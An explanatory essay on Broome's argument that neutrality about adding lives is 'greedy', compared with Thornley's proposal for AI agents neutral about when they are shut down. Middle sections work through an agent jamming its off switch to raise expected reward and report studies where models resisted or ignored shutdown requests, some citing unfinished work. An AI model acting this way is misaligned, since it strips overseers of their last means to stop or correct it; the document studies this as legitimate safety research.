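# Neutrality About Adding Lives and Adding Operating Time: Broome's Greedy-Neutrality Problem

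## Two kinds of neutrality: about new people and about running longer

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. In 1973 the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson wrote one of its most quoted sentences: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." He later recalled that his first paper on population, in 1967, had already argued that utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much happiness as possible, does not commit anyone to making happy people, only to making people happy.

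The Oxford philosopher John Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, called this attitude the intuition of neutrality. On his reading, adding a person whose life falls anywhere in a wide range of wellbeing makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. Effects on other people still count in the ordinary way, as when a new child delights her grandparents or crowds a school. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, distinguishes whether adding happy people is good for those of us already alive from whether it is good apart from any such effect. The intuition answers only the second question. It also has limits, since almost everyone thinks it bad to add a life full of suffering, and some people think it good to add an extremely good one.

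People seem to have different attitudes to prolonging a life and starting one. Broome argues that this isn't because the planet has enough people already, since existing people use up resources too, and yet societies work hard to keep them alive. Economists make the same distinction when they value a safer road. They count the benefit to the people whose lives it saves but leave out the children and grandchildren those people go on to have, though the descendants' wellbeing will generally add up to far more. Not everyone has the intuition that adding people is neutral. In *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, Carlsmith (2021) denies having it and thinks that creating someone with a wonderful life does something significant for that person. Broome does have the intuition but argues that we must give it up, because it is either contradictory or "greedy", meaning that a neutral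 addition can cancel a real harm.

A similar neutrality appears in research on artificial agents, computer systems that pursue a goal over many steps. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to be neutral about when they are switched off. Such an agent would still care how well it does in whatever time it has, but it would have no preference between a short run and a long one.

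### Ranking outcomes

Judging whether either attitude is coherent requires some logic of ranking. The basic relation is "at least as good as". A is better than B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. They are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. A betterness ordering ranks outcomes by this relation. A preference ordering ranks them by an agent's preferences, with "prefers" in place of "better" and "indifferent" in place of "equally good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that the two seem to share their logical structure, though they differ in subject. A preference always belongs to an agent, but one outcome can be better than another even if nobody prefers it.

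Two properties of orderings come up often. The first is transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Exact equality is therefore also transitive. The best-known argument for transitive preferences uses the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She trades A and ten cents for C, then C and ten cents for B, then B and ten cents for A. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and she would willingly make the same trades again.

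Some people also doubt that "equally good" is transitive. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee stand in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and may call each neighbouring pair equally good, yet she prefers one end of the row to the other. One reply is that she has mistaken a difference too small to taste for no difference. Broome assumes that "equally good" is transitive, and Thornley's theorems about shutdown assume transitive preferences, so the problem with neutrality does not come from rejecting transitivity.

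The second property is completeness. An ordering is complete if, for any two options, either one is better or the two are exactly equal. Much of economics and decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, but people's actual preferences often aren't. Sometimes this is harmless, as when someone knows which of five objects she likes best and has no need to rank the other four. She could presumably rank them if she had to. In other cases, further thought may not help. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

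### Exact equality and gaps

There are two ways to have no preference between two things, and the rest of the subject depends on the difference. If an ice-cream shop offers you two identical scoops of mint, you don't care which you get. But if the server stirs chocolate chips into one of them, and you like chocolate, you will take that one. You had no preference because you valued the scoops exactly equally, so any improvement to either one, however small, gives you a preference.

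In Thornley's example, he has no preference between pistachio and mint. Adding chocolate chips to the mint doesn't give him one, even though he always chooses mint with chips over mint without. His attitude to pistachio and mint is a preference gap, a lack of preference that survives some improvement or worsening of one option. It doesn't survive every change, since he would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it.

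Adding the chocolate chips tests whether a small improvement to one option breaks the tie. Philosophers apply the same test to value, and Ruth Chang named the reasoning the Small Improvement Argument. In Joseph Raz's version, a person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Broome calls two options incommensurate when neither is better and they are not equally good. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying in France with a mother who desperately needed him and escaping to Britain to join the Free French.

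A single numerical scale therefore cannot represent a gap as a tie. If pistachio had the same number as both mint and mint with chips, the two mints would have the same number as each other, but mint with chips is better. "Neither better nor worse than" is also not transitive, even in an ordering where "at least as good as" is. Plain mint is neither better nor worse than pistachio, and pistachio is neither better nor worse than mint with chips, but mint with chips is better than plain mint.

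Philosophers disagree about whether goodness really has gaps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* surveys the dispute. Some think that one career is better or the two are equal, but that we don't know enough to tell which. Others, including Broome in other work, think that "better" is vague, like "bald", and that the supposed gaps are borderline cases. Chang thinks that the careers stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

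Thornley doesn't have to take a side in this dispute, because he defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. On that definition, the ice-cream pattern is a way of choosing, and an engineer can check whether a given agent chooses that way. An agent with complete preferences never does, because all its ties are exact.

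### An agent that someone can switch off

Thornley divides an agent's operation into timesteps, at each of which the agent is in some state and takes some action. A trajectory is one possible "life" of the agent, the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown, when the agent stops running for good. For most purposes, a trajectory can be written as a list of rewards, which are numbers for how well the agent does by its own goal at each timestep. In the trajectory [5, 4], the agent gets 5 at the first timestep and 4 at the second, then shuts down, so the trajectory's length, or operating time, is two timesteps. Thornley's central condition, called POST, allows the agent to prefer one trajectory to another only if they have the same length. The agent can therefore prefer [5, 4] to [3, 4], but it has no preference between [5] and [5, 4].

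Agents rarely know when shutdown will come, so what they choose between are lotteries, that is, probability distributions over trajectories. Suppose an agent can leave its off switch alone or spend a little effort on jamming it. If it leaves the switch alone, it gets [5] with probability 0.6 and [5, 4] with probability 0.4. If it jams the switch, it loses one unit of reward at the first timestep, but early shutdown becomes unlikely: it gets [4] with probability 0.1 and [4, 4] with probability 0.9. The expected total rewards are

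- leave: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6
- jam: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.6

An agent that maximizes expected total reward jams the switch, even though jamming reduces its reward at either length, from 5 to 4 if it stops early and from 9 to 8 if it stops late. Its expected reward rises only because jamming makes the longer run more probable. An agent that was neutral about its operating time would not give up any reward to make a longer run more probable.

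*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the standard form of the problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third condition is included because an agent that does nothing could easily meet the first two.

Designers want to rule out resistance to shutdown because the off switch is their last resort when an agent goes wrong, and an agent with access to computers and people has many ways to keep it out of reach. They want to rule out seeking shutdown because an agent that would rather be off will drop its work, or misbehave so that somebody turns it off. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, rejects this second requirement and defends agents that aim at their own shutdown, on the ground that one that escaped human control would switch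 itself off before it did harm. The worry is that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this is not so serious. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

How far present systems resist shutdown is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of agents at work and gave seven current models a way to verify who had sent them. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in sessions from real developers' work. The highest overall rate for any model in any one setting was 11.7%, for the open-weights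 model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. In the developers' sessions, the same model failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop. Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine, and mentioned unfinished work. Others said that the request looked suspicious, which does not suggest that they cared about operating time, and the researchers do not treat a stated reason as proof of a motive.

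Thorstad is sceptical that results like these point to dangerous agents that nobody can stop. He examines an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Nothing in the task involved significant harm. Even if he is right, it would still be useful to know whether an agent could be designed to be neutral about shutdown, since that would not depend on getting every instruction right.

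### From lives to timesteps

Neutrality about operating time parallels Narveson's slogan about adding people. Adding a person at any level of wellbeing within some range is supposed to make the world neither better nor worse. Similarly, adding a timestep at any level of reward within some range is supposed to leave the agent without a preference. If Broome is right that neutrality about lives is incoherent, or coherent only if we accept absurd conclusions, is neutrality about operating time incoherent too?

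Betterness and preference share a logic, which is a reason to expect trouble for neutral preferences too. But Broome's claim is about what is good. By "neutral" he means neither good nor bad, and he sets aside the question of whether anyone ought to have children or may refrain. If his argument works, the intuition of neutrality is false, even if many people share it. An agent's preferences are not true or false in that way, but we can ask whether a given pattern of preferences is possible at all, whether an agent could keep it up over a long series of choices, and what the agent would do as a result.

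The agent's neutrality also differs from the human intuition. People who are neutral about creating lives are far from neutral about prolonging existing ones, and an extra timestep prolongs the run of an agent that already exists. Those who propose a neutral agent say only that it should have no preference about running longer. They do not claim that a longer run is worth nothing, since the user may be much better off if the agent works for another hour and finishes the job.

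## Broome's case against neutrality about adding lives

Broome thinks that public decisions depend on the intuition of neutrality far more than people notice. Besides road safety, they include changes to taxes, schools or social security, which affect what it costs to raise children and so lead to slightly more or fewer births. The population doesn't seem to return to the size it would otherwise have had, so a few extra people now lead to extra people in every later generation. If those lives had value, good or bad, it would probably outweigh the policy's effects on people alive today. Yet we normally judge such policies without counting these extra people.

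Broome's main example is climate change. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, he cites estimates by Tamma Carleton and colleagues that it will cause about 7 million deaths a year by 2100 in a pessimistic scenario, and about 1.5 million a year if the world makes moderately strenuous efforts against it. Climate change will also affect how many people ever live. When a young person dies in a flood, the children she would have had never exist, and neither do their descendants. Mass migration will affect birth rates too, and in Bangladesh alone ten million people live within one metre of sea level. Broome does not predict whether there will be more people or fewer as a result, but he expects the difference to be large. If we are neutral about that difference, it seems we can ignore it and conclude that climate change is bad because of the people it kills. Otherwise, we have to put a value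 on the change in population before we can conclude that climate change is bad.

Many people also have the intuition that human extinction would be terrible. This conflicts with the intuition of neutrality, because extinction is just an extreme reduction in the number of people who ever live. The conflict doesn't refute neutrality, since someone might think extinction bad for other reasons, such as the suffering of the last generation. Broome takes it as a reason to examine both intuitions before accepting either.

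Broome's argument is about goodness, so he accepts that it does not apply to the intuition if most people mean it as a claim about what we ought to do. The argument covers "subtracting" a person as well as adding one, where subtracting means not bringing her into existence rather than killing someone who already exists.

### At most one neutral level

Suppose we can measure how well each person's life goes as a whole, on a scale that allows comparisons between people, and the neutral range runs from 1 to 6. Four people exist in all of the following worlds, and a fifth exists in some of them.

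| World | First four people | Fifth person | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | does not exist | 20 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 21 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6 | 26 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 3 | 6 | 24 |
| E | 5, 5, 5, 3 | does not exist | 18 |

In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome describes a natural view he calls the strong intuition of neutrality: if adding someone makes the world neither better nor worse, the worlds with and without that person are equally good. This view leads to a contradiction. World B adds a person to world A at level 1, and world C adds the same person to A at level 6. Both levels are in the neutral range, so B and C are each exactly as good as A. Equal goodness is transitive, so B and C are equally good. But C is better than B, because it is better for the added person and just as good for everyone else.

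This argument needs little more than the transitivity of "equally good" and what Broome calls the principle of personal good. Rabinowicz (2009) quotes the principle in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*. It says that if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, then that world is better. Nobody loses anything in the move from B to C, so we don't have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

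The same reasoning works for any two levels, however close together. If adding someone at 4 and adding her at 4.1 were both exactly as good as not adding her, the two additions would be equally good, but adding her at 4.1 is better. So there can be at most one neutral level. Adding a person makes the world better if she is above that level and worse if she is below it.

The neutral level might still differ from one world to another. On average utilitarianism, the theory that the best world is the one with the highest average wellbeing, the neutral level for adding someone to A is 5, because a fifth person at 5 leaves the average unchanged. Broome rejects that theory because the average has to include everyone who ever lives, so whether it is good to add someone this century would depend on how well people lived in the Stone Age. He argues that the neutral level is probably the same for every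 world. But even if it varied, each world would have only one neutral level, and people with the intuition of neutrality think that a wide range of lives is neutral.

### Neutral additions that cancel harms

The obvious way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that A is equally as good as B and C. Perhaps A is incommensurate with each of them, like the two options facing Sartre's student. C can then be better than B, as in the ice-cream example. Broome calls this the weak intuition of neutrality, and he accepts that the argument about B and C does not refute it.

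World D causes a different problem. The fourth person's wellbeing is 3, down from 5 in A, and the fifth person exists at level 6. Broome suggests imagining someone who dies at sixty instead of eighty.

1. D is better than B. The same five people exist in both, and total wellbeing is 24 in D and 21 in B. D is also more equal, and its worst-off person has 3 where B's has 1.
2. Suppose that D is worse than A. Then A is better than D, and D is better than B, so A is better than B.
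3. But B is just A with a person added in the neutral range, so A is not better than B.
4. So D is not worse than A.

This is strange because one person loses two units of wellbeing between A and D, and the only other change is an addition that was supposed to be neutral. Broome says that a bad thing and a neutral thing should add up to a bad thing. Here the neutral addition has cancelled the loss, and in that sense the neutrality is greedy.

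D isn't better than A either. Rabinowicz shows why with a fourth world, which corresponds to E in the table. A is better than E, since the fourth person has 5 in A and 3 in E and nobody else differs. If D were better than A, it would also be better than E. But D is just E with a person added at level 6, so it is not better than E. A and D can't be equally good, because then A would be better than B, so they are incommensurate. Because of the addition, we can no longer say that the world is worse, although the harm has not become a benefit.

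Neutral additions cancel benefits in the same way. Suppose we raise the fourth person from 5 to 7 and add a fifth person at level 1, which gives (5, 5, 5, 7, 1). C is better than this new world because it has the same people, a higher total and more equality. If the new world were better than A, C would be better than A too. But C is A with a neutral addition, so it is not better than A. So a clear gain for an existing person does not make the world better if it comes with one extra person at level 1.

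If we judge worlds with the same people by total wellbeing, an added person at level 6 can cancel any loss smaller than 5, which is the width of the neutral range. The fourth person could fall almost to zero, and the total would still be higher than in B. A thousand added people at level 6 could cancel losses of nearly 5,000. The loss that can be cancelled therefore grows with the width of the range and the number of people added.

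Broome thinks greediness matters in practice because climate change will probably make a large difference to how many people ever live. If those additions or subtractions are neutral in the greedy way, they will probably cancel the badness of all the deaths climate change causes, and we would have to conclude that it is neutral rather than bad. The same would be true of most taxes and social policies, and there would be little point in working out their costs and benefits. Broome calls this absurd and thinks it refutes the intuition that adding lives is neutral.

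Broome also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone finding greediness strange. People who assess policies ignore the added person, so they would say A is better than D, since one of the original four is better off in A and the others are unaffected. But D is better than B, so they would have to say A is better than B, which contradicts the weak intuition. The weak intuition therefore cannot justify ignoring population, and Broome thinks nothing else could.

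### What the argument assumes

Someone who wants to resist the greediness argument has several premises to choose from.

- At least two levels of wellbeing are neutral. In the example they are 1 and 6. With a single neutral level, at least one of B and D would not involve a neutral addition.
- "Better than" is transitive, even when the worlds contain different numbers of people.
- Worlds with the same people in them are comparable even when some people gain and others lose, and D is better than B.
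- A harm together with a neutral addition should make the world worse. The proof that D is not worse than A does not use this premise, but without it the result would not be an objection.

Only the comparison of D with B requires us to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The principle of personal good does not settle it, because the fourth person is worse off in D. Ranking by total wellbeing would settle it, and so would a concern for equality or for the worst off. Broome asks us to accept only that the fifth person's gain can be big enough to outweigh the fourth person's loss, which he says doesn't require us to be utilitarians. Rabinowicz, who defends the intuition, accepts this step too, because rejecting it would mean treating the added person's wellbeing as less important than everyone else's.

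The step is less secure in large cases. Rabinowicz imagines two people at wellbeing levels 30 and 40 who both fall to 3, while a hundred people come into existence at level 3. The argument that this is not worse than the original world relies on a comparison with a world where the two people keep their 30 and 40 and the hundred have 1 each. Total wellbeing is higher when everyone has 3 (306 against 170), but each of the hundred gains only 2, while the original two lose 27 and 37. Rabinowicz notes that someone might well doubt that so many small gains outweigh two such large losses. The claim that neutral additions can cancel catastrophes therefore needs a stronger assumption about adding up wellbeing than the claim that they can cancel a small harm.

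Rejecting the comparison of D with B would not remove the problem, though. Cullity shows this with a different example in his review of Broome's 2004 book, *Weighing Lives*. In the example, adapted to the range used here, each world contains two of three possible people.

| World | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 1 | does not exist |
| Q | 1 | does not exist | 6 |
| R | does not exist | 6 | 1 |

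Only person 1 exists in both P and Q, and she is worse off in Q. Q also lacks one person who exists in P and adds another who doesn't, and both have lives in the neutral range. If a harm plus neutral changes makes a world worse, Q is worse than P. By the same reasoning, R is worse than Q, since person 3 falls from 6 to 1, and P is worse than R, since person 2 has 6 in R but 1 in P. So P is better than Q, Q is better than R, and R is better than P, which violates transitivity.

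This example does not require weighing one person's gain against another's loss, because each pair of worlds has only one person in common. So the problem does not come from total utilitarianism or any other way of trading wellbeing between people. A neutral range, transitivity, and the rule that a harm plus neutral changes is a change for the worse are enough to produce it. Broome defends transitivity as part of the logic of every comparative, including "better than", and Cullity finds this defence convincing. If we accept transitivity, we must give up either the neutral range or the rule. Broome gives up the range, whereas Rabinowicz and Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, keep it.

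### Why incommensurate, and where does the range end?

Broome has two other objections to treating neutral additions as incommensurate. One is that it is ad hoc. In the usual examples, incommensurateness comes from a clash between different values, as it does for Sartre's student. There is no such clash between A and B, because both worlds contain whatever value people's lives have, and one contains more of it. In the passage that Rabinowicz quotes from *Weighing Lives*, Broome writes that without some explanation the appeal to incommensurateness "seems a fudge". He doesn't prove that no explanation exists, so the objection has force only until someone provides one.

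The other objection is about vagueness. It would be odd if the neutral range had a sharp upper edge, so that adding someone at 6 was neutral but adding someone at 6.0001 was good. Suppose instead that 3 is definitely in the range and 6.5 is a borderline case. Then A is definitely not better than a world with a fifth person at 3. The world with her at 6.5 is definitely better than the world with her at 3, so A is definitely not better than the world with her at 6.5 either. But it is unclear whether that world is better than A.

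Broome used to hold that this combination is impossible. *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* states the principle behind his view, the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Applied to the example, it implies that the world with the fifth person at 6.5 is definitely better than A. But then 6.5 is definitely above the range, so it is not a borderline case. The same would be true of any other borderline level, so a range that definitely contained some levels could not have a vague upper edge. Since any such range surely would have one, Broome concluded that no level is definitely in the range.

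Broome no longer thinks that the collapsing principle is always true, because of a counterexample by Luke Elson. When choosing a holiday destination, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome accepts the counterexample but calls the property in it "highly contrived", and thinks that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases.

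Broome now relies more on the idea that comparisons come in degrees. If Sartre's student had better and better chances of reaching Britain, leaving would seem to become steadily better compared with staying. Vagueness can explain this, because leaving would be better under more and more ways of making "better" precise. But if there were a zone where leaving was definitely neither better than staying, worse, nor equally good, the comparison would not seem to change as his chances improved within that zone. Broome says this evidence is also inconclusive. The vagueness objection to a neutral range is therefore weaker than it was in 2004, but the greediness objection does not depend on it.

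### A single level in a vague place

Broome's own theory has one neutral level, ν. If w is a person's lifetime wellbeing, the value of a world is the sum of w − ν over everyone who ever lives in it. A person therefore adds to the world's value if their lifetime wellbeing is above ν and reduces it if their wellbeing is below ν.

To use the formula, we need to know where the neutral level is. Broome assigns zero wellbeing to a life lived constantly at the level where going on living is neither better nor worse for the person. He sets the neutral level for adding people above zero, as Bykvist (2007) points out. A life can therefore be worth continuing even though it would have been better not to start it.

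Both low and high neutral levels have implications that are hard to accept. Suppose the neutral level is 1. A million people at level 100 give a value of 99 million, but 200 million people at 1.5 give 100 million, so the enormous population of poor lives is better. This is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Raising the neutral level to 6 avoids that result, because lives at 1.5 now make the world worse. But so do lives at 5.5, which may be quite good for the people who live them. A million people in agony at −94 give a value of −100 million, while 300 million people at 5.5 give −150 million, so the world of fairly good lives is worse than the world of agony.

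Broome answers that the position of the neutral level is vague. One world is definitely better than another only if it is better at every admissible position of that level. If the admissible positions run from 1 to 6, neither of these unpleasant results is definitely true. A wider range of positions blocks more such results.

But a wide zone also blocks comparisons we want to make. Cullity compares a world of four people at 10, 10, 5 and 5 with a world of three people at 10, 10 and 1. The second seems clearly worse. It is worse for one of the worse-off people and better for nobody, and it has a lower total and a lower average. With the neutral level at 0, the worlds' values are 30 and 21, so the second is worse. With the neutral level at 10, the values are −10 and −9, so the second is better. If the neutral level could be anywhere from 0 to 10, the second world is therefore not definitely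 worse. Broome looks for the least implausible compromise on the zone's width, and he accepts that any compromise will be somewhat counterintuitive.

The same thing happens with A and D. The value of A is 20 − 4ν and the value of D is 24 − 5ν, so D is better if the neutral level is below 4 and A is better if it is above 4. If the level could be anywhere between 1 and 6, we cannot say that the harm to the fourth person has made the world worse. Vagueness is therefore just as greedy as incommensurateness. As Rabinowicz explains, Broome recognises this and replies that he isn't offering vagueness as an account of neutrality, so he isn't committed to neutral things cancelling harms. That answers the complaint about the meaning of "neutral", but it doesn't make climate change easier to judge. Rabinowicz asks why the claim that climate change is neither definitely good nor definitely bad should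 be more believable than the claim that its effects are incommensurate, and Broome's climate example doesn't clearly settle this. Broome concedes that the two views make little difference to practical choices.

Broome is also less opposed to a neutral range in his later work. In *Should We Value Population?* he concluded that there can be at most one neutral level, and he repeated this in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*. But in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* he says that the weak intuition "may nevertheless be true", greedy or not, because the right theory of population may well include incommensurateness. His *Publications to 5 July 2023* (2023) describes another of his chapters, from 2022, as setting out a utilitarian theory with a neutral range for existence. He has consistently held that we may not leave changes in population out of our evaluations, but he has been less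 firm on whether goodness has a neutral range.

Giving up the intuition makes moral judgements much harder. If additional lives are generally good or bad, we have to predict how each large policy will affect the number of people who ever live, and then value the difference, though we don't know where the neutral level is. Broome considers reducing this problem by discounting later wellbeing. Even a modest constant rate would make the lives of people a few centuries from now count for almost nothing. But it would also make the thousands of deaths in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the millions in the Second World War, because they happened earlier. People who discount usually avoid this by discounting only the future. Their ranking of events then depends on when they make it, so someone could do what was best at the time and later find, with no new information, that it ought to be undone.

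Broome is more hopeful about a version of the intuition that concerns responsibility. Consider a couple who could have a child whose life would be above the neutral level, so that having the child would make the world better. We may still think they do nothing wrong if they decide not to. Perhaps the intuition of neutrality was partly about this. Broome thinks it possible that the same applies to climate change, and that we are entitled to ignore its effects on population even though they may be very good or very bad.

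## How neutrality about adding lives is defended

Philosophers who keep the neutral range mostly accept Broome's derivation. They agree that world D, where the fourth person has fallen from level 5 to level 3 and a fifth person lives at level 6, is not worse than world A, where four people live at level 5, but they deny that this is a reason to give up neutrality.

Rabinowicz thinks that Broome uses "neutral" in two senses. In the first, adding a person is neutral if, on its own, it makes the world neither better nor worse. In the second, which Rabinowicz calls strong neutrality, the addition also never alters a comparison. If one world was worse than, better than or equally as good as another before the addition, it still is afterwards. World E, with the fourth person at 3 and no fifth person, is worse than A. Adding someone to E at level 6 gives D, so if the addition were strongly neutral,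 D would be worse than A too. D is not worse than A, so the addition is neutral only in the first sense.

Strong neutrality is by definition not greedy, but neither philosopher accepts it. Rabinowicz concludes that Broome has refuted a stronger claim than Broome's original intuition, which was only that adding a person has no positive or negative value in itself. Qizilbash makes the same complaint about Broome's 2012 book on climate change, where Broome includes non-greediness in the definition: if the added people are in the neutral range, then whatever is worse for existing people is worse overall. Johann Frick, another defender of neutrality, rejects that principle.

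This reply preserves the neutral range, but people can no longer use it as they did. Broome thinks the intuition was attractive because an added life seemed not to count against other values, so economists could leave descendants out when valuing a safer road. If additions are neutral only in the weaker sense, economists have to count those descendants.

### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz also explains what it means for A and D to be incommensurate. He starts from the idea that calling something valuable means saying that a favourable attitude to it is fitting. One world is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and two worlds are equally good if we are required to be indifferent between them. They are on a par if we are permitted to prefer either one.

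To find the permissible preferences, take Broome's formula and use any level in the neutral range as the threshold subtracted from each person's wellbeing. Each threshold gives a complete ranking of worlds, and every such ranking is permissible. With a neutral range from 1 to 6, three of the possible thresholds give these values:

| Threshold | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 14 |
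| 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −2 |

D ranks above B at every threshold, so D is better than B. A ranks above E at every threshold, so harming the fourth person makes things worse if nothing else changes. But the ranking of A and D reverses at threshold 4, as it does in Broome's theory, so we may prefer either. World B adds someone at the bottom of the range, so nobody prefers it to A, but a person who uses threshold 1 is indifferent between them, so preferring A is not required. We may also be cautious and use an interval of thresholds, preferring one world to another only if it ranks higher at each of them. Someone who uses the interval from 3 to 5 has a preference gap between A and D.

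For Broome, though, only one threshold is correct. Rabinowicz finds this "counter-intuitively dogmatic", since it implies that only one ranking of worlds is permissible, even if we can't tell which. Broome replied in 2009, in a passage that Qizilbash quotes, that opposite preferences are fine in matters of taste, but that this is implausible in moral matters. Qizilbash answers that public morality may require some preferences but none about whether an extra person exists.

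Rabinowicz answers Broome's charge of ad-hocness by saying that incommensurateness needs no clash of values, because the different permissible rankings explain it. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, asks why those rankings are all permissible. In other cases, opposite preferences are permissible because there are reasons on both sides and neither set outweighs the other. But if the added person has a good life and nobody else is affected, Nebel sees no reason to prefer the world without her. I think he is right that the definition doesn't answer Broome's question, because we still have to explain why the different rankings are permissible.

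Rabinowicz has the stronger case on vagueness. He cites Erik Carlson's example of two philosophers who differ only in rhetorical skill, which may or may not count towards philosophical excellence. The example works like Elson's holiday destinations, and adding a person near the top of the neutral range has the same structure. The range can therefore have vague edges and a definite middle. Broome acknowledged the force of Carlson's criticism in a footnote added as *Weighing Lives* went to press.

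### Rough equality and the width of the range

Qizilbash also holds that additions in the neutral range are on a par with the starting point, but he takes parity to be rough equality. If an excellent French meal and an excellent Italian one are roughly equal, a slightly better French meal need not be better than the Italian one, but a significantly better one would be. On the fitting-attitudes version, parity is not a kind of equality, and the definition sets no limit on how large an improvement might be needed to make one option better than the other.

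On the rough equality version, lives in the neutral range are merely satisfactory. Adding a flourishing life makes the world better and adding a miserable one makes it worse. Broome objects that this makes the range too narrow, since most people who have the intuition think that lives of very different quality are neutral. Suppose that wellbeing levels 1 and 6 are both in the range, and that a life at 6 is significantly better than a life at 1. Adding someone at 1 is on a par with adding nobody. Raising her to 6 is a significant improvement, so it should make the world with her better than the world without her, which would put 6 above the range.

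Qizilbash can respond in several ways. He can call an improvement in someone's life "significant" only if it makes the world significantly better, so the neutral range may still cover lives that differ a good deal by ordinary standards. He can also say that adding a flourishing life doesn't improve the world and that only adding a superlative one would. Or he can weaken the account of parity, so that a significant change in one direction settles the comparison but a significant change in the other need not. Adding miserable lives would then make the world worse, but the neutral range might have no upper limit. The fitting-attitudes version doesn't need any of these changes.

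A narrow range does have the advantage of limiting greediness. Qizilbash once suggested, as a "hunch", that an addition on a par with the starting point cannot justify any significant sacrifice. If losing two units is significant, the hunch implies that D is worse than A, which the derivation rules out when the range is from 1 to 6. If the range is so narrow that no two levels in it differ significantly, one added person can cancel only an insignificant loss. But if we add up wellbeing, a thousand added people can still cancel a large loss. Qizilbash doubts that the account should extend to cases where existing people lose.

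He has a separate answer to the charge that parity is ad hoc. A poet and a novelist may be on a par even if we compare them on achievement alone, because their achievements are of different kinds. Nebel accepts that this can happen but doesn't see how it applies to population, since being good for a hundred people and being good for a thousand don't seem to be different kinds of goodness. Nebel also considers Derek Parfit's suggestion that each extra person creates a margin of imprecision, which the value of her life must overcome before it affects the comparison. If so, the badness of a slightly bad life should have to overcome the margin too, and adding someone at −1 might not make the world worse, when it clearly does. And if a little badness is enough to overcome the margin, it's unclear why a little goodness isn't. Parfit later dropped the suggestion, partly because of these arguments.

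### Gaps with no limits

Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, reaches a much larger gap from a different starting point. He argues against the kind of utilitarianism that values happiness because it makes the world better, rather than because it is good for the people who have it. He thinks this treats people as containers, like milk bottles that matter only for how much they hold. In his view, Broome's theory still treats people this way, because subtracting a fixed amount for each person only makes the bottles leak a little.

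Bader wants a theory built entirely from what is good for people. Such a theory can add up gains and losses across a group and be impartial about who is in it, so it can compare any two worlds with the same number of people. Comparing worlds with different numbers would also require the claim that existing is better or worse for a person than never existing, which Bader rejects as metaphysically problematic. Rabinowicz accepts the claim and argues that a person's life can be better for her than non-existence, even though nothing would have been worse for her if she had never existed.

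If Bader is right, the five-person worlds are ranked by their totals, and so are the four-person worlds A and E, but no five-person world is comparable with a four-person one. D is therefore not worse than A, and neither is a world in which the original four people and a fifth all live at −100. Adding one person in agony to A doesn't make the world worse, and adding one with a wonderful life doesn't make it better. On a neutral-range view, each added person can cancel only a limited loss, but on Bader's view, adding one person prevents a loss of any size from making the world worse.

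Theories of neutrality differ on whether improving the added person's life can end the gap. With a neutral range from 1 to 6, adding someone at 1 leaves a gap with A, the world without her, but raising her to 20 ends it. Nebel argues that if comparability is transitive, such a limited gap must be parity rather than incomparability. The world with her at 20 is comparable both with A and with the world where she has 1, so A must be comparable with the world where she has 1. In Bader's theory, no improvement ends the gap. The POST condition on artificial agents has the same structure as Bader's theory, with trajectory-length in place of the number of people.

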